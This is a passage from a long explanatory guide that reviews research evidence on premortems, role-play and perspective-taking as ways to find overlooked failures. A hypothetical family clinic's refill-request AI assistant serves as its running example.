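| Silent writing | 3 minutes | Up to 20 minutes |
| Reading out | One reason each, in turn, until the lists run out | The same, on large sheets around the walls |
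| Fixes | The two or three worst problems first, the rest at another meeting | The whole team writes a remedy under every risk |
| Afterwards | The team rereads the list every three or four months | The risks go into the project's risk register |

Only the one-hour version clearly takes little staff time. A three-hour meeting of ten people uses 30 staff hours, about as much as Gilmore and Rowbottom's whole FMEA.

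### What each step is for, and how it goes wrong

EFCOG recommends inviting the project team, with a specialist from each area of the work. It also suggests adding "wild cards", experienced people with no direct connection to the project who tend to question what the others take for granted. The meeting should come early, but not before there is enough of a plan to criticise. Once work is under way, naming a risk can sound like blaming whoever is responsible for it, and some decisions are already hard to reverse.

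The briefing ensures that everyone explains the failure of the same plan. EFCOG wants the briefing to also cover the first period of operation after launch, so that people consider what could seriously impair the finished system. Software teams can easily get this wrong because the manager's plan often ends on release day. A team that hears only about the build will mostly give reasons for late delivery and overspending.

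Next, the leader announces that the project has failed. At Savannah River, the facilitator describes a failure so disastrous that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street, lawsuits have been filed and people have lost their jobs. According to the National Weather Service guide, Klein thinks that even people who worry about a plan unconsciously assume it will work, which limits what they consider. The announcement is meant to counter that assumption. If the leader finds it embarrassing and asks what could go wrong instead, the exercise becomes an ordinary critique session. The crystal ball in the one-hour version shows that the plan failed but not why. A leader who names a cause, such as a data breach, will get a list of ways to lose data.

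People write in silence because open discussion favours whoever talks most. In a blog post for MITRE, McDermott (2023) recalls a class on premortems that Klein taught at a conference in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda, then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away, and did not realise that the question was part of the lesson. People who won't question a workshop timetable will probably also keep quiet about a colleague's design.

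Three minutes is long enough for people to write down worries they already have, but probably too short to think through how a system will behave over several months. EFCOG's rule of thumb is to move on when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing.

Team members then take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has any left. This stops one talkative member from reading out a long list that includes everyone else's points. Klein has the project manager go first. This makes it easier for a junior colleague to be frank if the manager begins with a weakness in their own decisions, but it could hurt if the manager begins with an outside cause such as the state of the economy.

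Politics can spoil the search for remedies. In a paper on premortems in government for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that participants may use the exercise to water down a plan, or may delay it by trying in vain to remove all risk. The results, or news that the exercise took place, may also leak to the press or Congress. For these reasons they have run theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. An AI company that fears lawsuits might be tempted to do the same, but without a record its team couldn't reread its list three months later, and nobody could compare the list with what actually went wrong.

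The plan will also change after the meeting. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, proposes a "midmortem", which repeats the exercise halfway through the project. It draws on a field study of eight task forces, which found that teams are unusually open to changing how they work at about that point. Dickinson got feedback on the proposal from fourteen executive MBA students, but their feedback can't show whether a second session finds new failures. For a product built on someone else's language model, the day the supplier replaces the model may be a better time to repeat the exercise than the project's midpoint.

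### A premortem on the clinic's assistant

Suppose the family clinic runs a premortem, slightly extended to one hour, a month before patients start using its assistant. The project manager, two developers, a doctor, the nurse and the receptionist attend, along with a receptionist from another practice as the wild card. The manager briefs them for ten minutes, following one message from a patient's phone to the nurse's approval and then describing an ordinary week, including the weekend. Then the manager announces that it is six months later, the clinic has switched the assistant off for good, and nobody wants to talk about it.

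Everyone writes for five minutes. One developer writes that the model invented a side effect. The doctor writes that patients stopped coming in for check-ups because refills had become so easy. The receptionist writes that older patients disliked the assistant and phoned anyway, so the lines were as busy as before. The nurse writes that refill requests piled up over the weekend. When she reads out her line, the developers learn that nobody opens the queue until Monday.

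The other developer has written, "It missed an emergency." That is too vague to test, so the facilitator asks what the patient wrote and what the assistant did with the message. With the doctor's help, the group comes up with an example, a refill request that mentions chest pain in its last line. Klein's procedure has no separate step for turning worries into failure modes, so a team that wants failure modes has to add one. Remedies are then fairly easy to think of. The developers can write test messages that mix a routine request with a symptom, and the clinic can pay somebody to check the queue at weekends.

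The clinic's staff don't mention that some families share one phone, because they don't know it. The receptionist from the other practice might. If she does, the clinic will learn it because it invited her, and it could also have learned it from an ordinary conversation with her.

### The 30 per cent claim

An invented session can show how the steps fit together, but not how often real premortems work. Writers on premortems tend to repeat one figure on that question. Klein writes that research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989 found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". EFCOG repeats the claim as an increase of up to 30 per cent in the ability to identify risks.

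Collins corrects this in *The premortem*. In the 1989 research, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. If a team's list grows from ten entries to thirteen, the extra three may be real failures, restatements of failures already listed, or padding. The figure therefore measures the length of a list, not recall or false alarms.

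Certainty about the outcome seems to matter more than the imaginary date. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied the two separately and attributed the longer explanations to the certainty, not the shift in time. A leader could therefore probably drop the crystal ball and say that the plan will fail. Softening the announcement to "imagine it's next year and things may have gone badly" removes the certainty that led to the longer explanations.

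### Experiments on confidence

Premortems are partly meant to correct overconfidence, so several later experiments measured how confident people were in a plan. In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 university students evaluate a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu under one of five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a general critique, or a control. Collins reports that the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The researchers attributed these results to students treating the imagined failure as certain and concentrating on the reasons for it.

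Nobody carried out the flu plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students became more realistic or just more pessimistic. If the plan was sound, they should have been confident in it. One of the experimenters also invented the method, which makes independent replication more valuable than usual.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, partly replicates the earlier study, though Veinott worked on both studies. 53 students read an email in which a university's IT department reported a possible security breach and gave everyone five days to change their password. The students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed. Then one group imagined that it had completely failed and gave reasons, a second imagined that it had completely succeeded (a "promortem"), and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other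 two (p = 0.024), by roughly 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The groups averaged fewer than 20 students, so the true effect could be much smaller.

This experiment is more useful than its size suggests because it included a promortem group, whose students also imagined a definite outcome at a later time, but not a failure. Only the premortem group differed from the controls, so the later date and the certainty are not enough to lower confidence without the failure. In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss one.

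Confidence matters to a safety team only if it changes what people do. *Premortem light* describes a field experiment in which teams of army cadets, about 50 people in all, planned and completed six timed challenges. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the rest. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, fixated less on one approach, made fewer errors and took no longer overall. Because each team used both methods, differences in ability between teams can't explain the result. Errors on an obstacle are also stronger evidence than ratings on a scale. But cadets find out within minutes whether their plan works, while a team about to release an AI system may wait months.

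### Experiments on finding risks

Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan* reports the experiment most relevant to overlooked failures. It compared the premortem with brainstorming among 101 experienced programme managers and engineers from government and the defence industry. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned people to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two techniques. Every team then received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes.

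The researchers had based the plan on a historical case, so they knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior faculty members, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored every risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk that scored above 70 on both counted as a "quality risk". The panel also checked which risks matched the real case's "black swans", hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events that its planners had missed. The premortem teams listed significantly more quality risks, proposed more effective changes to the plan and were better at identifying the black swans.

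This is the best evidence in the literature on premortems, because it combines blind judges with failures that the experts had actually missed. But the sample was small. With four to six people in a team, 101 participants make between 17 and 25 teams, so each side of the comparison had perhaps ten. The quality score also favours originality, so a real but dull failure, such as a queue that nobody opens at weekends, might have scored too low on creativity to count.

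The premortem did not do better on every measure, either. The abstract of Gallop's thesis reports that it was superior "in three of the hypothesis tests", which implies that there were others. The researchers also counted how often members offered new ideas, built on each other's, gave different perspectives or criticised, and they surveyed participants on how well the team had collaborated. If those three tests covered the outcomes above, the premortem showed no clear advantage on these other measures. That would fit poorly with the researchers' explanation that premortems help teams to air different perspectives and stop ignoring what they would prefer not to know.

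Besides imagining that the project has failed, people in a premortem write in silence and take turns, unlike in ordinary brainstorming. Those two features may help by themselves. *Comparing the Outcomes of Nominal Group, Round Robin and Open Discussion* reports a field experiment with 2,614 auditors in which open discussion produced fewer unique fraud risks than silent writing or taking turns, which did equally well. Nobody in the experiment had to imagine that a failure had already happened. To isolate the effect of prospective hindsight, an experimenter would have to let two groups write in silence and take turns, and tell only one of them that the project had failed.

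Dickinson describes three other studies that favour the premortem. In 2009, Ken Trotman and colleagues found that 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms identified more and better fraud risks with premortems than with brainstorming. A 2017 study of 187 undergraduates in six classes found that teams that held premortems became better at taking each other's perspective, and that the gain lasted all semester. A 2014 study used premortems to look for cybersecurity risks and found that people with no technical background could readily contribute. This result is the most relevant to AI projects, where a nurse's knowledge may matter as much as an engineer's, although it concerns who can take part, not what they find.

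Veinott's group at Michigan Technological University also compared the premortem with imagining the worst-case scenario. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons the plan might fail, or how many solutions, people gave. In another, 82 people evaluated a complex plan that was new to them, some alone and some in groups, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons than those who imagined the worst case. A possible explanation is that people run out of things to say about a plan they already know well, whichever method they use.

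In both experiments, the two methods produced significantly different kinds of reasons. A team that has already listed its worst cases might still learn something from a premortem, and vice versa. But the experiments counted and sorted the reasons, so they can't show whether either method was better at finding real failures.

### The Savannah River record

The largest record of premortems on real projects comes from Savannah River. The first trial there produced 46 risks in about two hours. EFCOG reports that 39 premortems identified 1,232 risks over almost eight years, with an average of 32 per session and a range of 11 to 60. It calculates that the sessions on projects produced one documented risk every three and a half minutes. It says other methods produce a fraction of this but gives no figures for them.

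After the premortem, each project team at the site reviewed the work one element at a time, such as design, testing and start-up. This review resembles an FMEA in its coverage. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' risk registers, 313 (74 per cent) came from premortems, and the other 112 (26 per cent) appeared only in the later review. EFCOG concludes that premortems identify the vast majority of a project's risks.

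The order of the two exercises probably explains much of that result. The premortem came first, so it was credited with every risk that both methods would have found. If the teams had started with the part-by-part review, that review might have been credited with the 74 per cent instead, but there was no control group of projects that used this order.

Without the later review, which added 112 risks, the teams would have missed about a quarter of the risks they eventually decided to track. The added risks were about as serious as the others, since EFCOG found that the two methods turned up major, moderate and low risks in similar proportions. EFCOG suggests that the later review caught more risks because the teams knew more about their projects by then and because the review used guide lists that directed attention to specific topics. If the guide lists made the difference, the premortem's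 lack of structure, though part of its appeal, also leads teams to miss risks.

Many of the 1,232 risks may also never have reached a register. EFCOG graded the risks of 19 projects that had gone through both exercises. At the average of 34 risks per project, their premortems would have produced about 650. If the 313 come from those same projects, about half of the original entries never reached a register, perhaps because the teams merged or rejected them. The record shows that busy engineers will use the method for years and keep much of what it produces. But a register lists only what might happen, and EFCOG did not compare the registers with what later went wrong, so recall can't be calculated from them.

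### Blaming the weather

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022), in the proceedings of the Academy of Management, reports a significant problem with the technique. The poster for the same work describes three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. EFCOG, by contrast, states that premortems have no significant problems if people perform them correctly.

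Participants predicted basketball play-off or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons. Depending on the study, others imagined that they had done well (a "preparade"), imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise. Afterwards, everyone could try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction.

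The premortem again lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure also attributed more of it to things outside their control, such as luck and the weather, and less to their own skill or effort. They did no more than the other groups to improve their results.

A basketball fan can't control the players, so outside causes are often the right answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who imagined success at the same tasks gave fewer outside causes. A more serious objection is that Gandhi and colleagues tested imagined failure without most of the meeting that normally goes with it. Participants worked alone, online, on their own predictions and goals, with no colleagues whom the exercise could encourage to speak up and no project manager to collect the reasons and assign fixes.

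Nobody has tested whether AI developers shift blame in the same way, but some probably would. If the developers of the clinic's assistant were told that it had failed, they might write that patients misused it, that the supplier changed the model or that the regulator changed the rules. They might be less inclined to write that they never tested a message containing two requests. Two of Klein's own examples fit this pattern. One executive attributed the failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project to the chief executive's retirement, and another attributed it to a government agency's change of policy.

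An outside cause can still point to a real failure mode. Patients will misuse the assistant, and the supplier will change the model. The harm comes if the team treats the cause as bad luck and writes no remedy. For every outside cause, a facilitator could ask what the team did or failed to do that let it make the project fail. "The supplier changed the model" then becomes "we had no tests to rerun when the model changed", which a developer can fix in a week. Asking this question is untested too, but it takes only a few minutes.

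The blame effect may also depend on who takes part. The developers don't control the refill queue, but the clinic does, and the queue is part of the nurse's job. If the team includes people from every part of the system, more of the possible causes will be under some participant's control, which is another reason to invite more than the developers.

### Premortems on AI systems and by language models

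Premortems are often recommended for AI projects. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends them as a way to plan for worst cases, and compares them to the wargames that US defence and intelligence agencies already run. The experiments above did not test premortems on an AI system. The nearest case is Klein's story about the air-campaign algorithms that were too slow for laptops in the field, but that problem had more to do with the hardware and the users' patience than with what the algorithms computed.

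Many of the failures described in accounts of premortems are of this kind. In another of Klein's examples, a senior executive attributed a research project's imagined failure to a lack of time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned a time constraint during the 90-minute kickoff meeting. Suokas and Pyy's comparison of four methods suggests that standard hazard analysis is weakest on such matters. A premortem of an AI project may therefore be most useful for finding problems around the model, in staffing, deadlines and handovers. It seems less suited to discovering that a particular phrasing makes the model give dangerous advice, because the team may not know that until somebody tries it.

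Developers can also have a language model write the premortem. A model can list reasons for failure in seconds, but much of the case for premortems is that they free people to say what they already know, and a model doesn't need that help. It also lacks the nurse's knowledge of the refill queue unless somebody includes it in the prompt. Declaring that the system has failed might still help a model find causes, but the 1989 result came from people and may not apply to software.

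Veinott and Lehman (2024), in *Adaptive Planning*, compared students' reasons for a plan's failure with GPT-4's evaluation of the same plan. In this qualitative case study, which they describe as a first step, they examined how similar the two sets of reasons were, not which set contained more real failures. A model's list adds little if it mostly repeats the team's, and if it differs, somebody still has to check whether the additions are real.

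Forecasting would allow a stricter test, because the outcome eventually becomes known. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities (2025)* includes a prompt that asks the model to analyse two scenarios. In the failure scenario, a year has passed and the event has "definitely not occurred", so the wording keeps both the later date and the certainty. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes? (2026)* uses a prompt in which the consensus forecast was badly wrong. The model has to work backwards twice, first as if the forecast was too high and then as if it was too low, and look each time for the false assumption behind the error.

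A human team could also use the second design, since an AI system can fail in opposite directions too. The clinic could first assume that its assistant let through messages it should have stopped, and then that it sent the nurse so many harmless messages that she began approving them without reading them. Developers who have just been warned about the first failure are quite likely to cause the second.

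A team that uses a model's list should probably write its own first. A fluent list of 40 reasons could mislead people as the pruned fault trees did. The nurse may notice that weekends are missing from it and assume that somebody has already dealt with them.

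## Acting out the people involved

In role-play, unlike in a premortem, people speak for somebody else. They can do this together, which is called simulated interaction, or alone, which is called role thinking. In forecasting experiments, predictions from simulated interaction have been right about twice as often as those from role thinking, which has done little better than guessing. Busy teams will still tend to choose role thinking because it is quicker and needs no meeting.

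Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, gives a reason to expect that acting out a negotiation will forecast its outcome better than thinking it through alone. Someone thinking alone has to guess one side's offer, the other side's reply, the response to that reply and so on, and a wrong guess early on can spoil the rest. Role-players hear each offer and react to it, so they don't have to guess what the other side will do.

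### How to run a simulated interaction

Armstrong sets out a procedure, and the sessions in Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) followed much the same steps. The organiser first writes a short sheet for each role, describing who the person is and what they want. A separate description covers the situation, including how the people have got on in the past and what they now have to settle. Armstrong recommends keeping it to about a page, since players can't remember much more. The wording can also sway them, so it may be worth having two people write separate versions and giving each to different groups.

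Players read their own role before they read about the situation. In a 1995 study of a legal dispute that Armstrong cites, the 47 pairs who read their roles first reached different outcomes from the 47 pairs who read them afterwards. Each player also sees only their own sheet, so the nurse and the manager can each hold aims and facts that the other doesn't know about, as they would at work.

When Green's players met, they wore name badges, introduced themselves in character and could talk privately as well as in formal meetings. They could improvise as long as they stayed in role and kept to the description. Most sessions took between half an hour and an hour, and some players who had only half an hour complained that it was too short. At the end, each player wrote down what the group had decided, or what it would have decided with more time. Armstrong wants players to do this separately,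 in case they understood the decision differently. In a search for failures, such differences are also worth recording.

Forecasters usually give players a list of decisions to choose from, which makes the results easy to score. A team looking for overlooked failures should leave out the list and add an observer who writes down everything the players do that the plan didn't cover.

Researchers have not settled whether players should act as they would in that position or as they think the real person would. Armstrong notes that the two instructions can produce substantially different results and suggests running some sessions with each.

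### A session on the clinic's assistant

Suppose the clinic tries this with three people playing a patient, a nurse and a manager, while a developer answers for the assistant by following its actual rules. According to the players' sheets, the patient's tablets run out on Sunday, and she leaves for a two-week trip at noon on Monday. The nurse has one hour for the refill queue on Monday, before her first appointment. The manager has promised the doctors that the assistant will save time, and he wants the queue empty by ten.

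On Friday evening the patient asks for her tablets, and the assistant replies that it has passed her request to the nurse. By Saturday she has heard nothing, so she asks again in different words. On Sunday she books the first two appointments on Monday morning, because a booking is the only thing the assistant confirms straight away. On Monday the nurse finds 40 requests waiting, and the manager asks why they are still there. The nurse speeds up and approves the patient's request twice because the two messages don't look alike.

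The observer notes two decisions that nobody had planned. The patient used the calendar to get someone's attention, and the nurse stopped reading carefully to satisfy the manager. The team can turn these into failure modes: "The assistant files a repeated refill request as a new one, and the nurse approves both" and "Patients waiting for a refill book appointments they don't need". The developers can test that afternoon whether the assistant files repeated requests as new ones. The team had already learned from the premortem that nobody opens the queue at weekends, but not what a worried patient would do about it or how that would affect the nurse's work on Monday.

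The clinic also has to decide who plays whom. At least one player should be someone who does the job being acted out, rather than a developer or a language model standing in for them. Armstrong, though, cites a review in which political role-plays gave similar results with experts and novices, and a comparison that found few differences between elaborate and simple role-plays of doctors and patients. This suggests that a team can use whoever is available and needn't spend money on realism. But a forecaster's players can work from a written brief that already contains the main facts, whereas a team looking for failures wants facts that the organiser didn't know to include.

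### Forecasting how real conflicts end

Researchers have tested role-play mainly on conflicts whose outcomes they could look up. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, asked participants to forecast what the parties had decided in nine such conflicts. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. The researchers told two groups to think about how each party would see the situation. The first, 27 naval postgraduate students whom the researchers classed as experts, made 101 forecasts, of which 31 per cent were right. The second, 103 second-year students of organisational behaviour, made 107 forecasts, of which 33 per cent were right. But when groups of novices played the parties and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time.

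*Role Thinking* calls the effect of role thinking a "small improvement" in its journal abstract, but calls the same figures a "lack of improvement" in another version. The second wording seems fairer because, with about a hundred forecasts in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of three to five percentage points.

Green's earlier 2002 study compared role-players with specialists in game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. The conflicts included a strike by nurses over pay, an argument among managers at a steel company about building new plants, and a sit-in at a Dutch museum by artists who wanted government support. Green disguised most of the conflicts and emailed descriptions to 558 people, mostly members of the Game Theory Society, of whom 21 sent back forecasts. Averaged over six conflicts, the game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, students using their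 own judgement 28 per cent and student role-players 64 per cent.

Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts and dropped one. The game theorists' score fell to 31 per cent, the same as for students using their own judgement, while the role-players scored 62 per cent. Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than newer ones. The role-players' most common result was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists.

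| Study | Conflicts | Guessing | Thinking about it | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, 2001 | 5 | 25% | 16% | 56% |
| Green, 2002 | 6 | 27% | 28% (students), 37% (game theorists) | 64% |
| Green, 2005 | 8 | 28% | 31% (students), 31% (game theorists) | 62% |
| Green and Armstrong, 2011 | 9 | 28% | 33% (novices), 31% (experts), using role thinking | 60% |

Role-players seem to forecast better because they interact, rather than simply because they read more about the people involved. Armstrong gave the role descriptions to 48 pairs of participants, who discussed the conflict from the decision makers' point of view but did not act it out. Their forecasts were almost identical to those of people who had never seen the descriptions, though the test covered only two conflicts.

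The conflict that Green dropped in 2005 is a special case, because all the players were on the same side. They played the board of the drug company Upjohn after medical scientists had unanimously recommended taking its drug Panalba off the market. Armstrong ran this session with 83 groups in 12 countries. None withdrew the drug, and 76 per cent chose to keep selling it and fight the ban by legal and political means, which is what Upjohn had done. Of 71 people who answered as themselves, only 2 per cent said they would do the same.

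Other researchers gave the Panalba case to 44 people who each took the role of a board member but voted alone, as if they couldn't attend the meeting. Of these, 39 per cent voted to withdraw the drug, but when the same researchers had people play whole boards, no board withdrew it. Imagining oneself in the role was therefore a poor guide to what a group in that role would do.

In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, 65 per cent of participants followed orders to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum. Psychology students had predicted that 1 per cent would. When another researcher had 30 people who knew it was not real act out the experiment, 80 per cent obeyed fully.

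### Objections and independent tests

The four rows of the table overlap too heavily to count as four separate replications. The first three studies used only ten different conflicts in total, and the same 12 role-plays of an appliance maker's deal with a supermarket chain are included in all three averages. The two researchers who produced the results also promote the method. Armstrong told readers of Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that no other forecasting method had produced such large improvements in his career, which began in 1960.

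When Green's first results appeared, Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. Green therefore chose the three new conflicts from types that game theorists had written about, including a takeover battle and a dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. The game theorists improved to 39 per cent on these, but the role-players scored 63 per cent.

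It is less clear that the game theorists used any game theory. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict in the 2002 study. When economics students rated their explanations from 0 to 10 for how far they had applied the theory, the average was 2.2. Green accepts that the studies tested game theorists' judgement, not formal models. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, a comment on the 2002 study, Armstrong argues that its design favoured the game theorists, so role-play's true advantage is probably larger. That is possible, but Armstrong is the method's main advocate.

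A more serious problem is how the researchers chose the conflicts. Armstrong concedes that people who study past events may pick the interesting ones, whose outcomes would have surprised experts. This seems to have happened here. On the supermarket deal and the museum sit-in, only 3 per cent of the opinions Armstrong collected were right, while random guesses would have been right 33 and 17 per cent of the time, respectively. People do that badly only when the true outcome looks implausible. Role-play may therefore have a smaller advantage on ordinary conflicts.

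In one case that avoids this problem, Armstrong wrote up a dispute between American football players and team owners from reports published before negotiations began in 1982. Six of the ten role-plays ended in a strike, while only 27 per cent of the opinions predicted one. A newspaper published Armstrong's forecast of a strike that July, and the players later went on strike. The test was fair, but a single case is limited evidence.

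*Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012), a study by researchers who did not develop the method, tested roles in another setting. In Turkey, 39 MBA students formed 13 groups of three and forecast the sales of 20 products. In seven groups, the members played a marketing director, a production director and a forecasting executive. Their forecasts were off by 10.4 per cent on average, against 11.7 per cent in the groups without roles, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.215). With so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The task was also quite different from predicting conflicts, because the players had to agree on a number and the sales figures came from a formula, not from people reacting to one another. The study therefore doesn't refute the results on conflicts, but it suggests that assigning roles is not enough to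 make a group more accurate.

Roles did change how people behaved. In *Influence of differentiated roles on group forecasting accuracy* (Önkal, Lawrence and Sayım, 2011), 72 business students played the same three parts, and the roles reproduced the differences seen in real companies, where marketing staff tend to raise sales forecasts and production staff to lower them. But the scripts described those attitudes, so the players were partly acting out what the organisers already believed. The same could happen at the clinic if the manager's sheet says he is impatient, because the player's impatience would only repeat what was on the sheet.

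### From forecasting outcomes to finding failures

In nearly all these experiments, players or coders matched the result to an outcome on a list. For most of the conflicts in the 2005 study, the list was written after the dispute was over, so it included what really happened. A team searching for overlooked failures has no such list, and it most needs to find the failures that nobody would have thought to include. Armstrong suggests that role-players might identify outcomes that experts had not considered if the organiser doesn't specify the outcomes in advance. None of these studies tested that suggestion, so the value of simulated interaction for finding AI failures is inferred from its value for predicting decisions.

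Finding failures is in one respect easier than forecasting, because a forecaster needs the right outcome to be the most common one, while a safety team needs to see it only once. At the Dutch museum, the government gave in to the artists, but only four of the 14 role-plays (29 per cent) ended that way. That is a poor forecast, but a government team that had watched those sessions would have had surrender on its list of possibilities. If each session has a 29 per cent chance of producing a particular outcome, one session will miss it 71 per cent of the time, five independent sessions will all miss it 18 per cent of the time (0.71⁵), and ten will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time.

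Armstrong recommends about ten sessions for a forecast, half with one description of the situation and half with another. Green estimates that ten sessions would take the equivalent of 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to research and write the description. A team that already knows its own system should need far less time for the description, and repeating a session takes little time by comparison, so it is worth running more than one.

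As an editor of a new academic journal, Armstrong had to negotiate a new contract with the publisher and confidently expected the two sides to agree. Armstrong reports that they didn't, and that both suffered for it. When students later role-played the dispute, 42 per cent of the groups failed to agree, the outcome that Armstrong, an expert directly involved, had dismissed. Only 12 per cent of the people who gave an opinion expected that outcome.

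### Imagining people, experiencing their situation and asking them

Research on how well people read one another also casts doubt on role thinking. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether people understand someone better when told to adopt that person's perspective. Participants tried to recognise emotions from faces and postures, tell real smiles from fake ones, spot lies, and predict their partner's opinions and preferences. The experiments found no consistent evidence that the instruction made people more accurate. If anything, accuracy fell slightly, and confidence sometimes rose. In a survey about eight of these tests, 68 per cent of respondents expected the instruction to improve accuracy.

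The instruction did make participants less likely to assume that others thought as they did. But that assumption is often right. Married couples, for example, tend to hold similar views, and in an older study spouses would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by giving their own. Imagining another person's perspective replaces one's own view with a guess, which may be less accurate. Eyal and colleagues point out that many earlier studies chose groups known to differ, such as buyers and sellers, so any move away from one's own view would help. Developers and patients may also differ in this way. A developer who remembers that patients don't know how the assistant works benefits from the exercise, even if the developer is wrong about the patients in other ways.

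Asking people worked much better than imagining their perspective. In *Be Mindwise*, an excerpt from a book for general readers, Epley describes an experiment with 104 couples in which one partner predicted the other's answers to 20 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. Partners who simply predicted were off by 1.5 points on average. Those who first wrote about a typical day in their partner's life and tried to see things from their partner's side were off by 1.7. Those who had talked through the questions with their partner beforehand cut the error nearly in half. All three groups were about equally confident, which suggests that a team could learn nothing from an hour of role thinking and not realize it.

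Unlike a safety team, the couples who talked knew exactly which questions to ask. But an open conversation can still turn up things nobody thought to ask about. Epley retells a story from an American officer in Afghanistan, whose unit spent about two million dollars publicising a telephone number for reporting Taliban fighters. Few people called. The officers assumed that the villagers didn't know the number or didn't want to inform. When they asked the villagers, they learned that many had tried to call, but the Taliban shut down the mobile phone towers before coming into town. The clinic's developers could learn about the shared phones in the same way, by asking a patient how the clinic's messages reach her.

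Going through what another person goes through is an effective way to take their place. In the five experiments of *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, participants estimated how a stranger had felt about 50 pictures. Some watched the stranger's face, and others looked at the pictures. Those who saw the pictures were substantially more accurate, because people react to the same thing more similarly than most of us expect. Participants still overestimated how much they could learn from faces, even after trying both methods.

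For the clinic, this means a developer should use the assistant as a patient would before trying to imagine being one. The developer could send a refill request from an old phone on a Friday evening and wait until Monday for the answer. Then the team should ask patients and staff about whatever it can't experience, such as living with a long illness or having a father who reads one's messages. The team should save role thinking for what remains and treat the results as guesses to check. A guess can still be useful if it is easy to test. If a developer wrongly imagines that frightened patients write in capital letters, the mistake wastes only one test message.

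These findings are consistent with the results on simulated interaction, because someone who thinks alone about the nurse has only their existing idea of her, while a player who faces a nurse across a table gets new information every time she speaks. Asking people questions can't replace simulated interaction either. The people who answered the Panalba question for themselves were probably sincere when they rejected fighting the ban, but their answers didn't predict what boards did. Asking is better for learning facts and opinions, while simulated interaction is better for learning what people do to one another under pressure.

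### Role-play on AI systems

Microsoft designed a card game, Judgment Call, to bring role-play into the development of AI products. According to *Judgment Call The Game*, a short guide to the method, a team chooses a product or an invented scenario and lists its stakeholders, including indirect ones and people whom the product excludes. Each player then draws cards that assign them a stakeholder, a rating and an ethical principle. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* explains that the player writes a product review from that stakeholder's point of view, describing the technology's possible effects and harms. The principles on the cards are Microsoft's six: fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, inclusion, and accountability.

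For the clinic, a player might draw cards for the pharmacist, a low rating and reliability. The player could then complain in the review that two approvals for the same patient arrived on the same morning and that nobody at the clinic answered the phone. The cards help most by making someone speak for a person who would never have come to the meeting. The low rating also works partly like a premortem, because the player has to explain a bad result and can't argue that it won't happen.

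But the players write alone, so the game is role thinking followed by a discussion. The forecasting studies suggest that role thinking works less well than acting out the roles together. A team could easily strengthen the game by having two players act out what follows a review, such as the pharmacist's call to the nurse.

The deck may also narrow the search. Some critics of AI ethics toolkits argue that the toolkits limit discussion to the concerns they name and make broader ones seem out of place, much as people shown the pruned fault trees neglected the missing branches. For example, a player holding a card marked "transparency" is unlikely to ask whether the clinic should have bought the assistant.

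The game's designers reported that workshops with Microsoft's product teams brought up new ethical concerns. These concerns may have been new to the participants but already known to the company's privacy lawyers or safety testers. To show that the workshops found problems an ordinary review would miss, someone would have to compare the concerns with the results of an ordinary review of the same product and check which were real.

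Tabletop exercises are simulated interactions on a larger scale. Participants might play an AI company, its regulator and a hospital that uses its model, while a facilitator announces new events, such as a first report of harm and then a leaked email. Some findings are easy to check. If the players conclude that nobody at the hospital knows whom to call to have the model switched off, someone can ask the hospital the next day. Predictions about how governments or rival companies would behave in a crisis several years away are much harder to check, and impossible to check if the crisis never happens.

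The Panalba sessions suggest using such an exercise to examine whether an AI company's board would withdraw a model that was harming people. Directors asked individually will probably say they would. Having them act out the board meeting, with sales figures in front of them and a competitor's launch a week away, would be more informative.

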